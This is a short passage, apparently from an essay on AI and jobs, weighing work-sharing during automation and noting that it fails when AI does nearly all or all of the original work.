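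This could work well during a long transition, particularly if governments used some of the gains from AI to make up the lost pay. It works less well as the remaining work shrinks. If AI did 90% of the original work, each employee would have four hours a week. That might be pleasant for an accountant but is probably too little practice for a surgeon. In version B, no work needs a person, so there are no hours to share.
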